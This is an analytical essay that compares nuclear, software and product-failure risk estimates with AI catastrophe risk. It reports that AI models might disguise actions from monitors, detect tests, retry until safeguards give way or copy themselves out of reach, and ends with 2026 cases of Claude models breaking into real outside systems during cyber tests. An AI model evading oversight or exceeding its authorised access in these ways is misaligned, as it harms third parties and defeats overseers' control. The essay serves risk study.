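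Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Cold War treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Some researchers in Hatz's review are more hopeful about monitoring the chips. Amodei mentions a smaller measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has taken steps to set up. The hotline between Washington and Moscow gave leaders a quicker way to clear up misunderstandings, but the two countries' combined nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986.

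## Nuclear reactors: a risk estimated before the first major accident

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that had not yet happened. By 1975, commercial light-water reactors (the usual type, which uses ordinary water) in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. None had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats until it melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the rate at about 1 in 20,000, some 300 times lower. Several reactors have melted down since, so we can compare the estimate with events.

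The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll in which experts put the chance of a very severe accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer who led the 1975 study, replaced that single judgement with many smaller estimates, which his team could often base on data about pumps, valves and human error.

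### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the smaller faults that could cause it. These faults combine at AND gates, where all of them must happen, or at OR gates, where any one is enough. When the faults are unlikely and independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate and add them at an OR gate.

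Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can cool the core, but both send their water through the same valve. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. The core therefore melts down once in 5 million years. If the containment building fails in a tenth of meltdowns, a large release happens once in 50 million years.

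Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a fire in shared cables. In the last column of the table, this cause also disables the containment.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause stops both pumps | Shared cause also disables containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 925 |
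| Emergency cooling fails | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 850 | 1 in 850 |
| Core melt, per year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Large release, per year | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 8.5 million | 1 in 980,000 |

Each pump is equally reliable in all three columns, but a large release is about fifty times as likely in the last column as in the first. An earthquake could raise the risk further by also breaking the pipe. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that reactor calculations assume the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the reactor's protections.

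### The 1978 review

Critics attacked the 1975 calculations, and the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way, which for a core melt means between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reviewers were sure this range was too narrow but couldn't say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Poor treatment of failures with a shared cause had probably lowered the estimate, while ignoring operators' ability to improvise had raised it.

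One of the worst calculations concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. All three fail together once in a trillion attempts if rods fail independently, or once in a million if one failure in a hundred affects all three. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", since nothing showed that the two figures were equally far from the truth. An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, a risk 500 times as high.

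A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown, in March 1975, that a single cause could disable several safety systems that engineers had treated as independent. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. Staff repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's team later calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core.

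Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether that figure was too high or too low. The calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as random, with a 63% chance of happening sooner than it did. In fact, the valves failed because the tank they shared had run out of compressed air. The reviewers noted that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. Anyone who assigns a probability of disaster to a near miss, including those of the nuclear arms race, also has to decide which parts of it were due to chance.

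The reviewers also doubted that the study had found every important way for a core to melt. Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove it had found them all, but thought a major omission unlikely because it had screened thousands of possible accident paths. Some reviewers thought missing paths would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Another, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

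The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's findings. But Lewis and colleagues had also credited the study with showing which kinds of accident mattered most. The study had found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error contributed a large part of the risk, and the reviewers complained that the Commission's research and rules did not yet reflect this.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

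Six months later, in March 1979, an interruption to the water supply at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small leak when a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and made the problem worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

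By 1979, US commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that period was at most 2.5%, so a reader in 1979 could reasonably have concluded that the estimate was far too low. The record since then fits the estimate better.

In 1986 an explosion during a test destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

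A table from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) lists the ages of the 417 reactors operating in July 2026. These ages add up to about 13,900 reactor-years, and closed reactors bring the world total to roughly 20,000. The table below uses rounded totals.

| What is counted | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
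| Light-water reactors worldwide, Fukushima as one event | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.75 |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, Fukushima as three | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 0.75 |
| All power reactors, Fukushima as one event | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| All power reactors, Fukushima as three | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| All power reactors, with three smaller fuel melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |

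The smaller melts happened at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Fukushima should count as three events in an estimate of the chance that a given reactor melts, but as one in a test of a formula that assumes independent accidents, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors.

The top row is the fairest test, because Rasmussen's team considered only US light-water reactors. The team examined two in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. Chernobyl is weak evidence about the estimate because its reactor had a different design, which used graphite and lacked a full containment building. One core melt in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, so the US record can't refute the study's figure.

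In all six rows, the estimate nevertheless appears to have been too low, mostly by a factor of about three to five. That is near the edge of the range that Lewis and colleagues thought too narrow, and it is a respectable result for a rate nobody had observed. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, argued too confidently from operating experience that the core-melt estimate could not be too low.

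Other comparisons have been less favorable to Rasmussen's estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events, when a rate of 1 in 10,000, twice Rasmussen's, would have predicted about one. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), statistical studies have almost universally found that such calculations dramatically underestimate the risk of accidents. But some databases of nuclear accidents include fires, leaks and equipment damage that melted no fuel, so their totals can't be used to test an estimate of core melts.

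The later record also does not measure the safety of reactors as they were in 1975, because operators and regulators changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island. Those changes probably lowered the risk. When people fix the faults that an estimate identifies, the estimate will tend to look too high afterwards, so a good record is weaker evidence for the original figure than it seems.

The study was less accurate about the size of the largest accidents. It estimated the maximum property damage outside the plant at about $14 billion, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up after Fukushima at about 13.5 trillion yen, roughly twice the study's maximum after adjusting for inflation. Fukushima was outside the study's scope, but an accident that exceeded the supposed maximum did happen within decades.

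### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He classed technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident when several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

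Perrow thought safety devices could add to the problem by making the system more complex. At Fermi 1, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, causing fuel to melt. He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex but must follow strict central procedures when it is tightly coupled.

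Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found organisations that seemed to manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, which forced aircraft in the air to divert to bases on land. His commander publicly praised him the next day.

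Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, and a long safe period can't refute it, because an accident may still happen. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many others followed the same practices and failed. In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

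Fukushima fits Perrow's theory less well than Three Mile Island does. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, but had not acted on the result. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it on higher ground and it shut down safely. Better management could therefore have prevented the disaster, and a fault tree could have included it.

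Perrow's theory predicts serious accidents wherever many AI agents work together faster than people can follow. Faults that each look minor would combine to cause them, and adding more AI systems as monitors might create new combinations. The remedy would be to loosen the coupling between systems, for example by delaying important actions or keeping essential services able to run without AI.

The Berkeley research suggests that accident rates will differ greatly between developers. A company whose staff can stop a training run, report errors without punishment and rehearse emergencies should have far fewer accidents than one without these practices. We could test this by comparing companies' records, if they reported incidents in the same way. The prediction is less reassuring if competition pushes companies to abandon those practices. Nobody can rehearse the first deployment of a superhuman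 AGI the way carrier crews practise the same landing thousands of times.

### Fault trees for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions meet at AND gates:

- such a superintelligence is possible
- people build the "seed" AI that starts the process
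- containment fails
- people fail to give the AI safe goals
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6%. But the conditions may share causes. A hurried developer, for instance, might neglect both containment and safe goals. If the first condition had a 50% chance and each later one had an 80% chance given that the earlier ones held, the probability would be 16%. A long list of conditions can therefore make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. The tree also leaves out other kinds of AI disaster, and Barrett and Baum don't count the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself in their model.

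Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues tried to make the search for hazards more systematic in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting with familiar disaster stories. They ask how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would allow them. This produces risk bands with written assumptions, which avoid the false precision of an exact figure but still depend on the assessors' judgement.

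*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nuclear method transfers poorly to AI because it assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. A reactor has a known purpose and a limited set of parts, while a general-purpose AI system can do many things in settings its developers never considered. Its reasoning is also hard to inspect, and its errors may not be visible in its output. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, although European rules already call for developers to use "state of the art" methods.

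In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty arises partly because developers train AI systems rather than building them from components they understand, as engineers do with reactors. They also complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

That omission could matter more for AI than for reactors. Suppose a developer relies on a test before release, an automated monitor and a human reviewer, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. The developer would also have plenty of warning, because the test would miss about 10,000 dangerous actions for every one that got past all three checks. Lewis and colleagues likewise thought that independent safeguards gave engineers many chances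 to learn from partial failures.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as the AI recognising what its overseers look for and disguising its actions. About one action in 1,000 would then get past all three checks, a thousand times as many. More than nine in ten of the actions that got past the first two checks would also get past the third, so there would be much less warning. Unlike a pump, a capable AI system might learn how people inspect its work.

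Fault trees could still help developers find weak points, as they helped the 1975 study identify small leaks and human error. Relying on them for a total probability is riskier. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear industry and four others combine calculated probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They doubt that anyone can yet give strong guarantees for AI, because its workings are opaque. A regulator deciding whether an AGI was safe enough would therefore depend more on the calculated probability than a nuclear regulator does, and that probability would be based on much less data.

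## Software failure: what testing can and cannot show

AI systems are software, and people have trusted software with dangerous jobs for decades. A program fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out as a pump does. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore treat software failures as random only because the inputs are random. If the users or the surrounding equipment change, the failure rate can change even though the program is the same.

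### The Therac-25 and the first Ariane 5

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by AECL and installed at five hospitals in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

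The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter evened out and weakened the X-rays this produced. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction completed within that time. The software moved the equipment into position for electrons but kept other settings for X-rays. The patient received roughly 100 times the prescribed dose. The screen showed an underdose and "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The operator therefore pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

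AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again, and within days the same thing happened to a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. This took practice because the error appeared only when they typed fast enough, so someone who typed slowly could have tested the machine for years without finding the fault.

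The older Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students made unusual typing mistakes, but injured nobody because a separate circuit blocked the beam. AECL had left some of this hardware protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

AECL's risk figures made matters worse. Its 1983 fault tree left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL redesigned a switch and told hospitals that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it wasn't sure whether the switch had caused the accident. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed the claim and so didn't recognise an overdose there. A second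 patient at Yakima later died after an overdose that Leveson and Turner trace to a different programming error.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in that time, the 3/n rule would support only an upper bound of about one failure per 900 hours.

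The Therac-25 accidents unusually involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that in most computer-related accidents, the program does what its specification requires, but the specification is wrong or leaves something out.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way on 4 June 1996, breaking up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began and destroying four scientific satellites. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to guidance software reused from the Ariane 4. One routine, which had no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. The number had stayed below that limit on the Ariane 4 but exceeded it on the Ariane 5, which picked up horizontal speed much faster.

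The specification required a guidance unit to shut down after any such error, because its writers had mainly hardware breakdowns in mind and expected a backup unit to take over. The backup was running the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The software had worked for years on Ariane 4, but those flights did not show that it would work on Ariane 5. Nobody had tested the guidance units with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path, which would have exposed the problem.

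### Faults that outrun the people in charge

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing new trading software. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, and that function was still present on the missed server. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without tracking how many it had already filled. Knight sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

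An internal system had emailed staff about an error before trading began, but nobody acted on the messages. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function then started on those servers as well, which increased the damage. Staff were able to intervene, but losses of about $10 million a minute left them no time to find the cause. A limit that automatically stopped trading after an unusual loss would have helped more than a faster human response.

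The security company CrowdStrike caused a much wider failure on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and it regularly downloads files describing new threats. One file called for a 21st item of information when the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had never called for the 21st item, and its automatic checker passed the file because the checker also had a fault.

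CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. But they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and many needed repair by hand because they crashed again on restarting. CrowdStrike hadn't released this type of file in stages. If it had first sent the file to one customer computer in a hundred, about 85,000 might have crashed before anyone stopped the release.

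Neither failure came close to killing 1% of humanity. In both cases the software did nothing to stop people from switching it off or repairing it, so the damage ended once they understood the problem.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Regulators require some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. The 3/n rule, which follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim that equipment meets this requirement.

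| Upper bound on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 years | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

These bounds assume that test conditions match real use. Suppose a program always fails in a situation that arises in one of every 1,000 hours of real use but never in the tests. Passing 10,000 hours of testing would seem to rule out a failure rate above 3 per 10,000 hours, yet the program would fail about 10 times in 10,000 hours of real use. More testing of the same kind would lower the bound without changing the actual failure rate.

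Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

Fixing faults as testers find them doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain rarely show up. In one experiment, successive repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and estimated that the program would meet their standard after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

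Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If the same inputs make more than one version fail, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

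The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs but can't establish it for very reliable ones. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and a shared fault made them fail together once in 10 million, testers would probably see no joint failure in a century. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the joint failure rate would be about 300 times too low.

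Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If we know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore only 50%, and it would take 90,000 hours without failure to raise that chance to 90%.

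They also considered evidence from backup systems, good engineering practice and the record of repairs. Together with testing, this evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but those claims are still several orders of magnitude short of what the most demanding uses require. They didn't set a single limit for all software, because a few lines of code that shut down a reactor are much easier to check than an air traffic control system.

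In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. They also complained that nobody systematically recorded how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for software. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because the uncertainty remains even if nobody puts a number on it. That seems right, provided the number comes with a statement of how confident we should be in it.

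### Repairing faults before they do more harm

Aircraft fly safely even though nobody can test their software enough to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* attributes this safety to pilots and other systems, which can often prevent a software failure from becoming an accident, and to engineers, who correct faults once they appear.

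Suppose an aircraft's software has ten dangerous faults, engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure, and one failure in 100 leads to an accident. The expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is then at most 0.1. If the fleet flies 100 million hours in total, the average rate is at most one accident per billion hours. The software meets the target, although no test before the first flight could have shown that it would.

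This works only if people survive most failures, identify the cause correctly and repair every copy before the fault causes another failure. AECL did not identify the cause correctly. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows why repairing every copy is difficult. It spread through a flaw in Windows and locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including computers at English hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

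CrowdStrike could send its faulty file to millions of computers without anyone else acting, whereas a security flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. But a fix protects a computer only after someone installs it, and attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw is.

The WannaCry attack could have spread much further, but the security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped it by registering an unused web address he found in its code. He hadn't known that registering the address would have this effect. AI models that can find software flaws could help defenders repair them sooner, but attackers with the same ability would leave defenders less time for repairs.

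### What changes when the software is an AI model

Shared faults are at least as concerning in AI as in other software, since thousands of companies can build products on one model. Reuse is also normal, since people constantly give general-purpose models tasks that nobody tested them on.

Collecting hours of experience is easier for AI than for aircraft. A million copies of a model could run for three billion hours in about four months. But three billion hours of drafting emails would provide little evidence about how the model would manage a power grid, or what it would do with a real opportunity to take control. So for AI, the main limit on what testing can show is how closely the tests resemble the dangerous situation.

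Programs normally treat a test like any other input, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. Good results would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use, however many tests it passed.

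AI agents also differ from ordinary faults in that they may find a way past a safety device. The Therac-20's circuit stopped the beam every time because the software did nothing to get around it. An AI agent that can't complete a task one way may try another, which might bypass a safeguard. If a safeguard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing against each independent attempt, an agent that tried 1,000 different approaches would have a 63% chance of getting through. Physical barriers outside the agent's reach would help, but Leveson finds in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

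Trained AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. Engineers could find the line of code that destroyed the Ariane 5 and rewrite it. Because a trained model has no such line, developers usually have to correct it with more training or outside restrictions, and it is hard to tell whether the correction will hold in new situations. A general-purpose model also has no complete specification to check it against, which makes it difficult to prove in advance that it is free of dangerous faults.

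Unlike older software, a capable model may understand what people want. Knight's server couldn't recognise that sending millions of orders was an absurd way to serve 212 customer requests, but an AI agent might have noticed and stopped. That understanding could prevent many ordinary accidents, but only if the agent is pursuing the purpose of its task and not just its completion.

Bishop's argument is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting developers to control frequent, minor AI failures, since they can observe and correct them. It doesn't apply to a failure that leaves nobody able to repair it. Evidence about that kind of failure has to come before the first occurrence, from the testing that Butler and Finelli found inadequate even for ordinary programs.

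### Recalls and withdrawn drugs

Freitas-Groff looked for a defect rate among consumer products more generally, reasoning that AGI would also be a product whose makers might miss a serious fault. His figures are for the United States.

| Defect | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Car models recalled within 50 years | 58.5% |
| New drugs with any safety problem after approval | 32% |
| Car models recalled for a defect that could kill | 8.2% |
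| New drugs withdrawn for safety reasons | 1.35% |
| Meat recalled, by weight | 0.02% |

He also estimated the chance that a defect kills a user, which was about 1 in 5 billion for recalled meat. The weighted average of all his estimates is 2.29%, and the weighted geometric mean is 0.065%. He considers product defects the second least informative of his reference classes, after current AI systems, because it is unclear which defects correspond to a catastrophe.

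A recall rate also depends on how cautious regulators are. Freitas-Groff notes that the share of cars with reported defects has risen over time, apparently because people became more concerned about safety. He treats the rate of potentially fatal defects as an upper limit for defects in AGI that could cause extinction, since killing a driver is much easier than killing everyone. But he acknowledges that cars and drugs are easier to monitor than AGI would be, and that some people think any serious defect in a superhuman AGI would be catastrophic.

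Even a perfectly measured defect rate would be little guide to how much harm the worst defect could do. A count of withdrawn drugs, for example, includes the psoriasis drug Raptiva and the painkiller Vioxx as one defect each. Raptiva left the market in 2009 after a handful of patients developed a rare brain infection. Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004, after causing an estimated 88,000 or more cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

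The chance of a catastrophic defect is the defect rate multiplied by the chance that a given defect is catastrophic, and recalls measure only the defect rate. If 2.29% of products have a defect that kills at least one person, and the death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the chance that a product kills 80 million people is about 1 in 3.5 billion. With the same defect rate and an exponent of 0.34, Corral's figure for large epidemics, the chance is more than 100,000 times higher, about 1 in 21,000.

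Neither exponent applies to cars or drugs, whose harm has practical limits. A faulty brake endangers the people in and around one car, and a drug harms only those who take it. Manufacturers can also usually stop selling dangerous products and recall those already sold. An AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control might be impossible to recall.

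## AI incidents so far as a sample of what is to come

The record of AI product failures is much longer than it was in 2023, when Freitas-Groff used cars and drugs as analogies for AI. Where that record is good enough, it should replace the analogies, because evidence about AI systems is better than evidence about things that resemble them.

### What the AI Incident Database counts

The best-known record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a public register launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news story, of an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Editors decide whether the event fits that definition and group reports about the same event into one incident. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put the total at over 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new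 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

The register's editors interpret "AI" broadly. They include the false missile alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after a flight-control program reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the aircraft's nose down. Many people wouldn't call that program AI, because it followed fixed rules.

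A rising count does not show that AI is becoming less safe, because the count is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × failure rate per use × share of failures recorded

Suppose that in one year AI use doubles, the share of failures that are recorded rises by half, and the failure rate per use falls by a third. The number of recorded failures then doubles (2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2), even though each use is less likely to fail.

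The share of incidents that gets recorded is probably the hardest of the three to measure. A database built on news stories misses failures that happen inside companies, and the companies may miss them too. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, but the company only discovered this in August, while gathering old test records for an outside investigation. Several developers have now searched their records and published what they found, so the count for 2026 will partly reflect those searches.

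### Fitting a curve to AI deaths

Freitas-Groff estimated how many people each incident in the database had killed. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and extended them to eight billion deaths. A normal curve makes very large events practically impossible. A Pareto curve is a power law, like those fitted to wars and epidemics. The table shows the resulting chance that a serious AI incident would kill everyone.

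| Victims counted | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed directly | 0 | 0 | 1 in 205 million |
| Killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 0 | 1 in 3 million |
| Killed or repressed | 0 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 76,000 |

None of these curves passed a statistical test of fit. Even among the Pareto results, the answer varies by a factor of about 2,700 depending on which victims are counted.

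The main problem was a lack of data. Freitas-Groff thought that at most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and more reasonably fewer than ten. If there were ten, the smallest killed one person, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.65 (which roughly reproduces the middle row), the exponent's standard error would be 0.65/√10, or about 0.2. Within one standard error of 0.65, the chance of eight billion deaths ranges from 1 in 300 million to 1 in 25,000. Counting the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as an eleventh incident would make the estimated chance 20 times higher, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the aircraft's control program counts as AI.

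The results were also inconsistent. The average estimate for a single year was about 13 times the average for the whole lifetime of an AI invention. The yearly figure also exceeded the estimate for all AI companies or patents since 1982, which Freitas-Groff called a fluke of the fit. His summary of the fifty-year risk gives an average of 0.07%, a maximum of 0.10% and a geometric mean of 0.14%, which is impossible because a geometric mean can't exceed the maximum.

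It was also unclear which companies to count when calculating the rate of incidents. "Critical" incidents were those that killed many people or seriously disrupted a country, or came close to doing either. About 0.03% of all AI companies since 1982 had been involved in one, compared with 11% of major AI companies.

Freitas-Groff therefore called the record uninformative about extinction. He added that even a valid curve would probably underestimate the risk from more advanced AI, because the recorded deaths came from weaker systems. More data from such systems would reduce the error in the exponent but wouldn't solve that problem.

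Deaths since 2023 have also been hard to classify. For example, parents have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenage users. An analyst could count such a death as directly caused by AI, indirectly caused by AI or not caused by AI, and the choice would change the fitted curve. The most useful additions to the record are nonfatal cases from 2026, because researchers have detailed logs of what the AI systems did.

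### The break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

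In each test, the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. The four cases were:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
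- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

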